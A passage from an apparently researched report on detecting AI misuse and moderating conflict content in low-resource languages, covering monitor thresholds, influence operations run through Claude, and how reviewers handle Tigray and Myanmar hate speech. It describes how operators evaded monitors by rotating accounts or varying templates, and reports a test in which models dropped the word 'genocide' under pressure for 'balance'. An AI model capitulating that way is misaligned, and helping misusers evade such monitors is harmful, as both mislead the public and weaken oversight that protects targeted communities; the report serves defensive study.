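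They moved the cut-off, using 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from each language, and strengthened the harm signal in any request that scored above it. The Gemma model's refusals of harmful Burmese requests rose from 54.9% to 85.1%, while its refusals of harmless ones rose only from 3.8% to 5.8%. The Qwen model's refusals of harmful Amharic requests rose from 4.4% to only 32.2%. In about two-thirds of Qwen's remaining failures, the new cut-off correctly identified the request as harmful, but the model answered it anyway.

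That last failure matters less to a monitor, because a monitor only has to raise a flag and doesn't need to change what the model does next. If the result holds for commercial models, a provider could read harm scores from inside its own model and set a separate threshold for each language, without building new classifiers. Labelling sixty-four examples should take far less time than the year that Facebook staff estimated for one classifier.

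But 32 harmless examples are far too few to set a threshold for real traffic. Even if none of them triggered a flag, the actual false alarm rate could still be as high as 9%, or 90,000 false alarms in a million messages. Providers can avoid this problem because they have plenty of ordinary traffic in most languages, nearly all of it harmless. They could set each language's threshold to flag a manageable share of that traffic, then use the labelled harmful examples to check how much misuse it catches.

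By contrast, *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) found that prompts in such languages connect only weakly to the parts of a model's activations associated with safety in English, whether translated literally or adapted to the local culture. The two findings may be compatible, because a weak signal can still separate harmful requests from harmless ones. But the study suggests that a monitor built from English activations would have a weaker signal in these languages. Its evidence is correlational, and Aziz and colleagues studied only three fairly small models, so neither study settles what happens inside Claude or ChatGPT.

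*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes an open guard model, says that a guard can do well in English and badly in other languages because its "decision boundary was never exercised" in them. To detect this problem, a provider has to test each language separately, because tests in English won't show that a threshold tuned on English is too high for Amharic.

### Signals in how accounts behave

Sabadin and colleagues propose another way round the language problem, which is to monitor for what a message does, such as asking a child to keep a secret or cutting someone off from friends. They argue that these acts recur in every language, even though the words differ. They haven't tested whether this works, and a program still has to understand a language to recognise the act. Behavioural signals depend less on language, because a monitor can check many of them without reading the messages.

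On 11 September 2025, several news websites published almost identical articles about the conflict between the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other. The sites belonged to a network of about 70 false news sites that Anthropic traced to a single Claude account and linked to LKM Company, a French advertising agency. The network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. A classifier that checked the articles' wording would have had to work in all of those languages. Many of the articles were also rewritten versions of genuine reports, so a single article might have contained nothing to flag.

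The signs of a common operator were the same in every language. Each request to Claude specified the same machine-readable layout, with exact character limits and three or four internal links. The operator had registered the sites' domains from France within ten weeks and hosted them together. More than 250 fake accounts on X, most of them created in June and July 2025, commented on the articles. Anthropic could see the request template in its own records, but it had to look outside Claude for the rest.

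Someone still had to look for these signals, and Anthropic found the account through investigations already under way into influence operations in the region. Counting articles by topic wouldn't have singled out Congo, which was the subject of only 318 articles, less than 4% of the total. But in the network's first weeks, most of the fake personas following its X accounts had ties to Congo, and its Congolese news page was the most shared. The articles about Congo usually supported the Congolese government's position. Anthropic suspected that customers with a stake in the conflict had paid for them, but couldn't identify anyone. The template and hosting led only to the agency, not to its clients.

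In the other case, one operator in the Gaibandha District of Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to avoid usage limits and detection. This person wrote Bengali fake news supporting the Awami League, the party that lost power after the July 2024 uprising, for video streams aimed at rural supporters who couldn't read well. Zhang and colleagues count Bengali as a low-resource language. The structure of the requests exposed this operation too. A program requested fixed batches of 15 headlines, three detailed stories and 15 image prompts. Another script queued the finished videos on YouTube up to a month ahead.

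Anthropic counted at least 1,500 headlines, 300 stories and 1,500 image prompts. At 15 headlines, three stories and 15 image prompts per batch, each total comes to 100 batches, or between three and four per account. A monitor that checked each account separately would have found only light use of an automated tool. Only a comparison across accounts, by layout, payment details or connection, shows that one person was producing fake news in bulk. The operator had also named the program "fake_news_3.py" and written that "no one knows the news is fake". A monitor for English could have caught the file name even if it couldn't read the stories.

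Behavioural signals miss misuse by a lone user who makes a single request, because there is no pattern to detect. Someone might ask a chatbot once, from one account, to polish an accusation against a neighbour and add his home address, and the request would look ordinary. The posts about Meareg Amare could have begun this way, and comparing timing or templates would not have detected them.

A detector built only on known patterns also misses new ones. Anthropic expects the Bangladeshi operator to return and has built detection around the operation's methods. This should work if the operator reuses the script, but may not if the operator writes another or asks a model to vary the layout of every request. Looking for accounts that resemble each other in any way is harder to evade than looking for known templates, but it flags more innocent customers.

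Sometimes the harm lies entirely in the words. When supporters of Ethiopia's government began calling Tigrayans "daytime hyenas", a speechwriter would have behaved the same way whether or not they used the phrase.

Behaviour can also make legitimate accounts look abusive. A Kenyan operator in Anthropic's report had Claude write political posts in batches of exactly 50, made to look like spontaneous opinions, and used the same template word for word to advertise shops. News agencies, translators and online retailers also send thousands of requests in a fixed format, often from several accounts, and a monitor that acted on the pattern alone would ban many of them. Behaviour can show which accounts are linked and which deserve a closer look, but a person or an automated system has to read the content to decide whether it is prohibited.

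### Translation or review in the original language

The cheapest way to check content in a hundred languages is to translate it into English and apply the English safeguards. AfriGuard's results seem to support this approach, since most models judged its requests more accurately in English than in African languages. However, that gap is closer to the most that translation could recover than to what it would recover in practice. The requests were originally in English, and Azime and colleagues translated them into African languages with Google's software and had native speakers correct the results. The English versions are therefore free of the errors that a provider would introduce by translating a user's Amharic.

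In 2018, Facebook's software translated a call to kill Muslims as a sentence about a rainbow. Machine translation has improved a great deal since, but it still makes important errors. Zhang and colleagues had native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali check 945 translated requests from a standard safety test, and about 11% had noticeable problems or worse. Across the whole test, the errors included "hot-wire a car" becoming "warm a car" and "roofie a drink", which means drugging it, becoming "steal a drink". Translation quality explained only about 1% of the differences they were studying between languages, so most errors did little damage. But a few removed the harmful meaning entirely, and an English safeguard cannot detect harm that is missing from the translation.

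A correct translation can also lose the threat. The native speakers examined 30 requests that were perfectly translated but got very different results from their English versions. In 12 of them, the idea was foreign to the culture or the request carried a different weight there. Five seemed less threatening, less specific, or more formal or casual than in English. The sample is small and covers only translation from English, but the problem is likely to be worse in the other direction during a conflict. "Junta" translates correctly from Amharic but doesn't show an English reader that the speaker means Tigrayans. Chala's test of Amharic and Oromo posts also suggests this problem, since the Perspective API missed most of the hate speech even in translations made by people.

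Translation works at any hour, covers rare languages and lets one team apply one set of rules. Native-language review costs more, takes longer to arrange and exposes private conversations to more people. A sensible system would use the two for different jobs.

In the earlier invented example, a million messages include 1,000 violations, and a weak classifier finds 40% of them in the original text. A second classifier, added here, works on English translations and finds 60%. Each wrongly flags 0.5% of the permitted messages, and their mistakes are unrelated.

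| Messages flagged by | Violations | Permitted messages | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original-language classifier | 400 | 4,995 | 7% |
| Translation and English classifier | 600 | 4,995 | 11% |
| Either one | 760 | 9,965 | 7% |
| Both | 240 | 25 | 91% |

Reviewers who can read 1,000 messages would find about 107 violations by sampling at random from those that the translation route flagged. They would find about 277 if they first read the 265 messages that both classifiers flagged and then a random 735 of the rest. The real gain would be smaller because the classifiers' mistakes would overlap. Both might flag a journalist who quotes a slur, for example, and both might miss a new code word. But the gain requires changing only the order in which people read the messages.

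Native speakers are most useful on messages where the two classifiers disagree. If the original-language classifier flags a message and the English one doesn't, translation may have removed the insult, and someone who reads both versions can tell. The provider can also use these cases to find words its translation software gets wrong. Native speakers should check a flagged conversation before the provider bans someone based on a translation.

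For languages that a system handles badly, Sabadin and colleagues similarly recommend sending uncertain cases to reviewers who speak the language instead of acting on them automatically. Like Chala, they worry that a lack of flags can look like a lack of abuse. A country with few flags might therefore need more attention from a provider, particularly if people there use the model heavily and nobody has tested the monitor in their language.

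## What local knowledge adds to review

A reviewer fluent in Amharic can still mistake the social media post "Clean the cockroaches" for kitchen advice. During the Tigray war, the Ethiopian government and its allies regularly called Tigrayans cockroaches, and a reviewer who doesn't know this can't tell that the post is about getting rid of people. One expert on the conflict, who had been in Tigray during its communications blackout, missed the meaning, while another, who lived abroad and had been archiving harmful posts about the war, recognized it immediately.

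### Seven experts and 340 posts

*What a New Study Reveals About Content Moderation in Tigray* (Iyer, 2025) describes a study by several universities and the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which was founded by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru. The researchers used keywords to collect 5.5 million posts about the war from X. Over four months, seven people who knew the conflict labelled 340 of them. They were journalists, activists and a former content moderator, and between them they were fluent in Amharic, Tigrinya, Arabic and English. Each week they worked through 55 randomly chosen posts, for no more than an hour to limit distress, using a rulebook based on X's own policies. They then met to discuss the posts they had labelled differently and recorded the reason for each disagreement.

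The experts labelling the posts disagreed 71% of the time at first and 40% after five meetings, according to allAfrica's *Social Media Platforms 'Failed to Adequately Moderate Genocidal Content' During Tigray War*. One dispute was over the word *Woyane*, which means "revolutionary" in Tigrinya. Eritreans use it for the TPLF, but Tigrayans don't. During the war, the government and its allies used the Amharic equivalent to imply that all Tigrayans belonged to the party. The annotators learned about these differences only when they discussed why they had labelled a post differently. Nuredin Ali, one of the researchers, explains in Data & Society's *How Tech Platforms Fail to Protect Societies in Conflict Regions* that whether a word refers to a party or an ethnic group can decide a case, because platforms may protect only the ethnic group.

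Reviewers could judge other posts only if they knew about the events behind them. One post carried the hashtag #FakeAxumMassacre, although survivors had described the killings in Axum and Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the Associated Press had corroborated their accounts. A reviewer who had never heard of Axum would see only an opinion about the news. No single kind of expert was enough, because the journalists in the group were better at spotting misinformation and the activists were better at spotting slurs against particular communities.

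How much disagreement a study finds depends heavily on which posts it includes. Chala's two coders, who sorted Amharic and Oromo posts into hate, counterspeech and neutral, scored 0.97 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. But Chala chose the posts deliberately and left out the unclear ones, while the Tigray posts were drawn at random. A larger group also coded the Tigray posts, using a more detailed rulebook, which left more room for disagreement. Moderators disagree in calmer settings too. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026), a study of 4.3 million moderation records from 24 Reddit forums, found that moderators disputed one case in seven, often because they couldn't tell what the user intended. A company should expect regular disputes and shouldn't assume that they mean its reviewers are careless.

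### Votes, scores and silence

Commercial moderation often settles disputes by majority vote. The researchers found that 51% of the labels chosen by majority vote differed from those the group reached by discussion. This doesn't prove that discussion gives better answers, because there are no verified correct labels to check against, and sometimes one annotator persuaded the rest. But moderators told the researchers that in ethnic conflicts, the larger group wins votes whether or not it is right. Tigray has about 6% of Ethiopia's people. If a company drew panels of three at random from the whole population, about five in six would include no Tigrayan, and only one in a hundred would have a Tigrayan majority.

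The researchers interviewed 15 commercial moderators who had worked for a large platform through the same outsourcing company. The company tested applicants' cultural awareness with questions about public figures and political events, which anyone can look up. Moderators often received posts in languages or dialects they didn't know. A quality analyst told the researchers that "it's not about what you know" but about what the policy says. Moderators whose accuracy fell below the standard twice in a row faced penalties. Accuracy presumably meant agreement with the company's official answer, in which case a moderator who recognized a new slur before it was added to the policy would lose marks for a correct decision. The interviews cover only one contractor, and others may treat dissent better, but any company that scores reviewers this way gives them a reason not to voice disagreement.

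### Rumours of atrocities in Raya Kobo

Some disputes concern claims that nobody can check. In late July 2021 a Facebook user posted in Amharic that the TPLF had killed and raped women and children in Raya Kobo and other towns in the Amhara region, and that Tigrayan civilians had helped. The Oversight Board's *Alleged crimes in Raya Kobo* describes four decisions about the post. Meta's Amharic classifier gave the post a low score, but it still reached a human reviewer, partly because Meta samples posts with both low and high scores to improve the classifier. A reviewer from the Amharic team removed it as hate speech, and a second upheld the removal on appeal. When the Board took up the case, Meta decided its reviewers had been wrong and restored the post. The Board then ordered it removed again under a different rule, which bans unverifiable rumours that add to the risk of imminent violence.

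The two reviewers had reached the outcome the Board later endorsed, but Meta couldn't learn from their decisions because its moderators record which policy a post breaks but not why. Meta didn't even know whether the two had applied the same part of the hate speech policy. If each had written a sentence explaining their decision, the staff who overruled them would have known what an Amharic speaker had seen in the post.

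Differences in translation also made the post harder to assess. In the version by Meta's regional team, Tigrayan teachers, health workers and merchants were leading TPLF fighters to their victims. In an outside vendor's version, these people appear to be the user's sources. The user accuses Tigrayan civilians in both versions, but in the first, an angry reader also learns which neighbours to look for. The comments were less ambiguous. One commenter called for people to "stand together for revenge", and another asked whether the brothers and sisters were ready to settle the matter.

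The Board knew of an investigation by the UN and Ethiopia's human rights commission, which found that both Tigrayan and Amhara civilians took part in abuses in late 2020. That investigation didn't cover Raya Kobo in July 2021, and a blackout kept journalists and observers out. The Board accepted that true reports of atrocities can save lives by warning people. It objected that this post gave no information about a specific threat, was not useful as documentation, and included no circumstantial evidence, which it said the user could have added without endangering his sources.

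One objection to the rule is that nobody can verify claims during a blackout, so it could silence real witnesses when they most need to be heard. The Board's test partly answers this, because a witness can usually give details that a rumour lacks. But someone has to know the place well enough to judge those details, such as whether the fighters had reached the town by the date in the post.

An AI provider may see how a user put a claim together, though it has no comment thread to consult. One user might ask a model to tidy up notes from interviews with residents and another might ask it to invent three residents, yet the published posts could look identical.

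### BSR's advice on staffing

In 2018, three years before the Raya Kobo case, BSR advised Facebook on how to staff a team for Myanmar. It passed on requests from local people, who wanted reviewers to see a post with its whole comment thread rather than single comments. They also wanted Facebook to search for copied-and-pasted posts and send posts about Myanmar to reviewers who knew the country. Facebook told BSR that it was already aware of these points or handled different kinds of cases in different ways.

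BSR recommended spot checks for bias and a team with a mix of ethnicities, languages and perspectives that understood Myanmar's dialects, covered all hours, and included engineers as well as policy staff. It found that discriminatory beliefs persisted among the country's teachers, politicians and religious leaders. A reviewer who shared those beliefs could understand a hateful post and see nothing wrong with it, so fluency alone wouldn't have protected the Rohingya.

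Staff in Myanmar would face pressure from the authorities, so BSR proposed a compromise. Ideally, in the long term, a small part of the team would work in Myanmar and keep in touch with people on the ground. The rest would work alongside Facebook's decision-makers in offices such as Singapore, Ireland and the United States, and cover Myanmar's night hours. BSR suggested hiring expatriates who could leave Myanmar at short notice, and advised waiting before placing anyone there because Facebook had just banned the army's commander.

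BSR's advice leaves a trade-off unresolved, because the people who can leave most easily often know the place least. A Rohingya or Shan reviewer with family in Myanmar can't fly out when the army takes offence. An AI provider can avoid part of the problem because it doesn't need an office in a country to read flagged conversations about it. It could hire people who have already left. They lose touch over time, but the annotator who recognised the cockroach post shows that a person abroad can stay informed by reading what people at home write.

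### Misusers who can borrow fluency

Until recently, outsiders who wanted to pass as local needed local help. Anthropic describes an operator who worked in Chinese, spoke no Arabic and used Claude to try to recruit informants in Syria who might have access to Uyghur fighters who had recently joined the new Syrian army. The operator used other tools to copy messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels, then had Claude turn them into profiles of people who were under financial stress, separated from their families or disillusioned with the cause. The operator also picked out targets with relatives still in Xinjiang, the Chinese region where most Uyghurs live. Anthropic notes that using those relatives as leverage would require help from Chinese domestic security.

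Claude then drafted messages in Syrian dialect, some offering payment, and translated the replies as they arrived. The operator also had it play an Arabic-speaking "expert" who checked the drafts for dialect, military vocabulary and psychological effect. Claude refused requests for covert interrogation and for fake personas on a large scale. Anthropic judged with low confidence that the operator was a contractor for Chinese state security.

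Clumsy Arabic might once have exposed such an operator, but platforms and targets can no longer rely on that clue. Anthropic had another clue in the operator's instructions to Claude, which were in Chinese and explained the plan. An investigator who read only the Arabic messages might have seen a friendly chat about money and the army. A team therefore needs people who know each side, and knowing the attacker's side often means knowing its bureaucracy. In a related case, a Chinese unit that compiled files on clergy and religious minorities had Claude list each target's *zhuāshǒu*, or "handles", a party term for leverage over a person. A general translation could easily miss the threat in that word.

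In another case, Anthropic linked an account with high confidence to officials of the United Arab Emirates, which Anthropic says had critics at the UN over its conduct in Sudan's war. The user used the identity of a real Sudanese human rights organisation and had Claude write testimony for two named people to give at the UN. Any reviewer could have read the text without a language barrier, but one who knew the organisation could also have asked it whether the testimony was genuine.

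### What models know about a conflict

A model that can write Syrian dialect for a recruiter might also give an investigator the local knowledge they lack. *Can AI Make Conflicts Worse?* (Kryshtal, 2026) tested how nine configurations of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI handle conflicts. The test used 15 scenarios from places such as eastern Congo, Ukraine, Myanmar and the Balkans, plus five variations of each, including one where the user pressed for "balance" and one where the user used slurs or code words. Each configuration was tested in 90 three-turn conversations. An AI judge scored each conversation from 1 to 10, and a score of 7 or more counted as a failure. A failing model might, for example, present genocide denial as a legitimate side of a debate.

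Overall failure rates ranged from 6% for GPT-5.4-mini to 47% for Grok 4. Models failed most often under pressure for balance, when five of the nine configurations failed 80% to 100% of the time. When asked to make a summary of the Srebrenica genocide more neutral, Grok 4 removed the word "genocide" from the title and presented the courts' finding as one view among several.

| Configuration | Unvaried scenarios failed | Failed under pressure for "balance" | All 90 conversations failed |
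|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13% | 100% | 40% |
| Grok 4 | 20% | 87% | 47% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 20% | 87% | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, extended thinking | 7% | 7% | 8% |

Slurs and code words were the next biggest source of differences between the models. The best models failed none of the conversations involving them, and Grok 4 failed 60%. In one conversation, an aid worker preparing a health project in Rakhine State complained that "kalar communities" were now calling themselves Rohingya. Grok didn't remark on the slur, and called Rohingya identity "a point of contention", which is close to the Myanmar government's position.

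The first two columns and the slur results each rest on only 15 conversations per configuration, so a model that showed no failures could still have a true failure rate of almost one in five. The judge gave similar scores when it repeated the exercise, but consistent scores aren't necessarily correct. Kryshtal did have two peacebuilding practitioners score a sample without seeing the judge's results, and used their scores to calibrate the scale. All the conversations were in English, and several of the models were small or old. The test also measured how models answer users, not how well they review other people's conversations. A model that goes along with a slur when answering a user might still flag it when reviewing a conversation.

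The results by region matter most for a monitoring team. The models did worst on Israel and Palestine and on Ukraine, the conflicts with the most news coverage, while their results on Rwanda were among their best. Myanmar fell in the worse half for six of the nine configurations. Kryshtal suggests, but did not test, that models learn about old conflicts from courts and scholars and about current ones from rival news accounts. If so, they are least reliable on current conflicts, where a provider needs them most. Their information also goes out of date. The genocide case against Myanmar was still pending when Kryshtal wrote, so a model trained then has no information about the court's November ruling.

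Wording can mislead a model even when it has the facts. *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?* (2026) changed single words in descriptions of conflict events, some of them in Cameroon, and found that models' classifications shifted with words such as "engaged", "executed" and "brutally". If armies describe raids as engagements and their opponents describe them as executions, a model that relies on those words will tend to favor whoever wrote the report.

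Local people can also help train a model. *Human-AI Collaboration in Conflict Analysis* (Cheboi, Hawke and colleagues, 2026) describes how peacebuilders in Kenya and Sudan defined the problem, labelled thousands of posts and worked with engineers on classifiers. The Sudan classifier was right on 92% of posts it hadn't trained on, but most posts contained no hate. The published averages imply that it found only about 31% of the hate speech and that slightly fewer than half of its flags were correct, so it couldn't work alone despite good local labels.

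An investigator also needs more certainty than the recruiter in Syria did. The recruiter needed Arabic good enough to get a reply, and could see from the replies whether it was working. An investigator has to be right about what a stranger meant, and usually gets no reply that would reveal a mistake. A model can still help by translating, listing possible meanings of a term and finding background. Park, Jeong and colleagues (2025) concluded in *LLM-C3MOD* that moderators from outside a culture can contribute to reviewing its hate speech when language models support them properly. That lets a provider spread the early work among more people and reserve its few local experts for cases that depend on local meaning.

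### An arrangement that could work

A sensible arrangement would centre on a few permanent analysts, each responsible for a region. They would follow its conflicts, read the hardest flagged conversations and know whom to ask when unsure. Researchers and the Oversight Board have already used most parts of such an arrangement, though on far fewer cases than a provider would have.

Reviewers would consult outside experts on paid retainers. For the Raya Kobo case, the Oversight Board commissioned a research institute at the University of Gothenburg that draws on more than 3,200 country experts, a translation company and an advisory firm on geopolitics. A provider could buy similar help, but some places have few experts to hire. In the Reuters Institute's *In Ethiopia, fact-checking can be a matter of life and death*, fact-checker Rehobot Ayalew said that fewer than ten people were doing the job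 full-time in a country of over 130 million. If several companies hired them away, the public would lose their work. Part-time retainers would do less harm, and they should continue between wars. In 2025, less than three years after the ceasefire in Tigray, DAIR's *Social Media Platforms Are Spreading Violent Warmongering Content Encouraging All-Out War* warned of new incitement between Ethiopia and Eritrea, including a video that threatened to "turn Tigray into dust".

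Research teams have settled disputed cases in several ways. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) used three annotators for each combination of language and country, and screened them for knowledge of local usage. *ALTO* (2026), a collection of posts about gender-based abuse in Africa and the Levant, used two annotators per language and an expert who resolved their disagreements. In Kenya and Sudan, at least three people labelled each post, the other annotators then checked the posts marked as harmful, and the group discussed the posts they disagreed on most.

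A provider could have two reviewers from different communities read each flagged conversation separately and each write a sentence explaining their view. If they disagreed, they would meet with the regional analyst and an outside expert, and record what settled the disagreement. Cheboi and colleagues resolved ties in favour of the less serious label so that their figures would be a minimum. That suits research, but a tie over a possible threat to somebody's life should go to someone more senior.

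Discussing disagreements takes a lot of staff time. Suppose a team receives 100 flagged conversations a week and two reviewers each spend ten minutes on every one, about 33 hours in total. If they disagree on 71 and four people spend 15 minutes discussing each, the discussions take another 71 hours. If the reviewers learn to agree more often and disagree on only 40, the discussions take 40 hours. In this invented case, that saves 31 hours a week, close to one full-time job.

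A team can keep what it learned in those meetings in a shared glossary. Each entry would record who uses a term, about whom and since when, and give a harmful example, a harmless one and a review date.

| Term | Ordinary meaning | Use to watch for | What a reviewer has to find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Woyane* | "Revolutionary" | All Tigrayans as members of the TPLF | Who is writing, and whether they mean the party or the people |
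| "Junta" | A military government | Tigrayans in general | Whether the text is about Ethiopia |
| "Cockroaches" | Insects | Tigrayans | What the writer has said about Tigrayans elsewhere |
| *Zhuāshǒu* | A handle or grip | Leverage over a person | Whether the document profiles individuals |

The Kenyan and Sudanese annotators worried that language changes faster than anyone retrains a classifier. A provider that uses a large language model as a monitor could add a new entry to the model's instructions the same day. Each entry should prompt the model to consider the question in the last column, not to flag every use of the term.

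Adding reviewers from several communities reduces bias but doesn't remove it. Some of the Sudanese annotators labelled posts immediately after atrocities in their own country, and they concluded that no human could do such work without bias. Spot checks can at least reveal a reviewer who is consistently harsher on one side. The work also harms reviewers. In *Content moderation*, Gebrekidan (2024), who reviewed Facebook content in Africa through a subcontractor, collected other moderators' accounts of mental illness and drug dependency. *ALTO* trained its annotators to recognise and limit trauma before they started. DAIR's limit of an hour a week isn't possible for permanent staff, but a provider can hire enough reviewers to rotate them.

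Staff may also be in danger from the people they investigate. A government that learns who reviews conversations about its dissidents could threaten the reviewer's relatives, the same pressure the operator in Syria was looking for. The dissidents would be at risk too, since the reviewer can read private conversations. A provider should therefore keep its experts' names secret and send them excerpts without account details. But an expert sometimes needs details such as where the user lives or what they asked the day before to interpret an excerpt, so the regional analyst has to decide in each case how much to reveal.

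## Warnings from outside the company

People who live near a conflict often recognise a dangerous post before anyone at the company hosting it does. Their warning helps only if they know where to send it, it arrives, someone can read it, and that reader can reach a person with the power to act. In Myanmar and Ethiopia the warnings came early, but the best-recorded ones were held up at one of these steps.

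### Years of warnings

Local organisations in Myanmar began raising concerns in 2012, but Facebook did not ban the army's commander until August 2018. The company had also dismissed warnings from the UN. One person who reported posts told BSR that at times it felt as if "Facebook has outsourced the job to us", and that they didn't have the resources to do it. Others said much the same. The same person spoke of "a strong desire to be collaborative, but not to be relied upon". BSR advised Facebook to fund organisations that supported its enforcement work. Money would solve only part of the problem, because a volunteer group reports what its members and contacts happen to see. A company that relies on it will miss whatever the group misses, and will lose its source of reports if the group has to flee.

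In Ethiopia, Abrham Meareg had only the reporting tools available to every user, and Facebook replied in November 2021, eight days after his father's murder. Some Ethiopian organisations had a direct channel to the company, but they also regularly waited weeks or months for a reply.

### Meta's trusted partners

Meta's trusted partner programme gives selected organisations a separate channel from ordinary users for reporting threats, incitement and hacked accounts. Meta also depends on them when enforcing some of its rules, for example to judge whether a false rumour is likely to lead to violence.

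In February 2023, Meta's partner programme had 465 partners covering 122 countries. *Safety at Stake* (2023) reviewed the programme using the views of 24 partners, about 5% of the total, from every major region. It was published by Internews, a non-profit that supports independent media, which is itself a partner and has received money from Meta for other work. Internews proposed a joint review in 2021, and went ahead alone after Meta agreed but withdrew the following year. It chose partners from groups it already knew, because Meta keeps the list secret for partners' safety and declined to pass on an invitation. Partners with grievances may have been more willing to take part, and Meta said the small sample didn't give a full or accurate picture.

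Almost all the partners had waited more than a month for at least one reply from Meta, and over a third had waited several months. Internews reported incitement against LGBT people on 21 June 2022, and Meta answered 232 days later that the posts broke no rule. After the Russian invasion of 2022, partners in Ukraine usually heard back within 24 to 72 hours, which they hadn't before. Internews concluded that Meta could respond quickly anywhere if it assigned enough people, and the improvement in Ukraine once the country became a priority supports this.

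A quick answer could still be wrong. One partner reported posts that falsely called a man a member of Islamic State, including one with a doctored photograph. Meta replied that the posts didn't break its rules. After the man was killed, the partner wrote again with a link to the news, and Meta took the posts down. Another partner tried to explain that "go kiss him" meant "go kill him" in the local context, and found Meta uninterested. Both partners gave the company local knowledge, but whoever received it didn't accept it or couldn't act on it.

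Outside Ukraine, the partners who fared best bypassed the official channel and messaged someone they knew at Meta on WhatsApp or Signal. One partner's results improved dramatically after Meta put a new person in charge of the partner's country who understood the issues and answered messages late at night. Groups without such a contact had to use the official channel, where reports could be lost. Meta accepted emails only from approved addresses and told Internews that an organisation could register no more than six. A partner who wrote from any other address got no notice that the message had failed.

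Internews made ten recommendations. The main ones were to:

- redesign the programme together with the partners and staff it properly
- publish targets for both the average and the longest response time, and report results to each partner
- let partners mark their own most urgent cases
- give each partner a named contact who knows the country and can act on or prioritise cases
- explain who makes decisions and how
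- send an automatic notice when the system rejects an email

The last of these would cost almost nothing. The others need staff, but perhaps not many. Meta told Internews that the channel received about 1,000 reports a month and that more than 50 people worked on the programme, but didn't say how much of their time it took. Handling 1,000 reports a month would take about three full-time people at half an hour per report, or 12 or 13 at two hours per report, plus more staff to cover nights and many languages.

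### The programme since the review

In May 2023 a Facebook user in Haiti posted a video of people trying to break into a police cell to lynch a suspected gang member. A trusted partner reported it 11 days later, and Meta took another eight days to remove it. The Oversight Board then asked Meta to assess how well it handled partners' reports. Meta's *Measuring Performance of the Trusted Partner Channel* (2025) gives the results.

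| | April to June 2022 | April to June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Items reported | Over 11,800 | Over 49,200 |
| Cases resolved within five days | 69% | 81% |
| Median time to a final response | 1.02 days | 0.87 days |
| Items sent on for policy review | Over 40 | Over 600 |

The median case closed within a day, but nearly a fifth of cases still took more than five days, and reports had quadrupled. If slow cases contained as many items as quick ones, the number of items waiting longer than five days rose from about 3,700 to about 9,300 a quarter, even as the percentages improved.

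Meta's figures conflict less with Internews' review than they seem to. One partner that reported often told Internews that most replies came within five days, while around 20% took weeks or never arrived, and Meta's figures are similar. They don't show whether the complaint about Ethiopia is justified, though, because Meta breaks them down by continent, which averages Ethiopia with the rest of Africa.

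The programme was still running in 2025. In its human rights report for that year, Meta (2026) says it removed more than 60,000 items because of partners' reports. If partners kept reporting at the mid-2024 rate, Meta removed about three in ten of the items they sent. Meta may have rejected many of the rest, but partners also ask it to restore accounts, which doesn't count as a removal.

The same report describes a case in which Meta acted on an outside warning. Its staff had followed the fighting in eastern Congo since late 2021. In 2025, partners alerted them to escalating violence and a growing risk of attacks between communities. Meta then formally designated a crisis, which lets it use emergency measures faster. Partners also advised on which false claims might get people hurt.

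Other groups say the service is getting worse. The helpdesk at SMEX, a Lebanese digital rights organisation, took 106 cases of content targeting women in the first half of 2026. SMEX says platforms now respond more slowly and engage less. It also cites a case the Oversight Board decided that June, in which a threatened journalist had to use her connections at Meta to get the content reviewed. DRF (2026), the Digital Rights Foundation in Pakistan, told the Board that harmful posts which resurface months or years later often get low priority when escalated, including through the trusted partner route. Helpdesks see the cases that go wrong, so their experience doesn't show how platforms handle a typical case. But Meta's response times in the table end in mid-2024, before it cut its moderation workforce, so they can't be used to rebut the criticism.

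### Tips about operations that used AI

The two influence operations that Anthropic found through outside tips had the highest and lowest ratings for reach in its report. The Russian operation in the Central African Republic had the highest.

The tip came from INPACT, the investigative group behind the project All Eyes on Wagner. Wagner was a Russian mercenary company with a large presence in the country. The project's *Manufacturing Enemies* (2026) draws on 1,400 leaked pages from Politology, Wagner's former influence branch, which Russia's foreign intelligence service now controls. Wagner created Radio Lengo Songo in 2017 and funded it. In May 2024 the station published a photograph of Joseph Figueira, a Belgian-Portuguese consultant for an American NGO, and described him as an arrested American spy. According to *Propaganda Machine*, an investigation by the journalists' network Forbidden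 Stories, a budget from that month set aside nearly $100,000, partly to run the station.

Anthropic could see activity that the leaks didn't cover. A Russian speaker in Bangui, the capital, was using Claude to write the station's material and employment contracts that demanded loyalty to the president and to "Russia and its contingent". The same person forged documents from the gendarmerie and the defence ministry. Claude refused a request to name real people as militants, which was meant to draw security forces to them, and the operator turned to anonymous sources instead. Most of the content looked like the work of an ordinary local journalist. Anthropic credits the outside investigators with prompting its review and independently confirming who was involved.

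Anthropic doesn't say when the tip arrived or how long the company took to act. All Eyes on Wagner published an article on Politology's use of ChatGPT and Claude on 7 July 2026, two months before Anthropic's report. Outsiders tend to notice an operation once it has an audience, so it makes sense that they found the one on national radio. Their tips may therefore come too late to prevent harm, so a provider still has to look for operations that nobody has noticed.

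Anthropic learned of the Kenyan operation, which it put in Category One, from OpenAI. OpenAI had reported "recidivist activity" on its own platform, meaning that someone was coming back after earlier misuse. Anthropic investigated and found an account writing political posts, many of which praised the energy minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices. Someone who loses access to one model can move to another, so a ban at one company is a useful lead for the others.

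Neither company has published what OpenAI passed on, but a useful tip needn't include any conversations. Anthropic released a sample of the domains in the French advertising agency's network of false news sites, along with an identifier from their shared hosting that tied the sites to one account. Any company can search its own records for these. Platforms could also share more information of this kind. SMEX notes that the Oversight Board has encouraged them to coordinate on violent threats, which spread quickly from one site to another.

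### Microsoft and the Israeli military

In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store vast numbers of Palestinians' intercepted phone calls. The articles prompted Microsoft to open a review (Reuters, 2025). On 25 September, 50 days after the Guardian's story, Microsoft cut the unit off from some of its storage and AI services.

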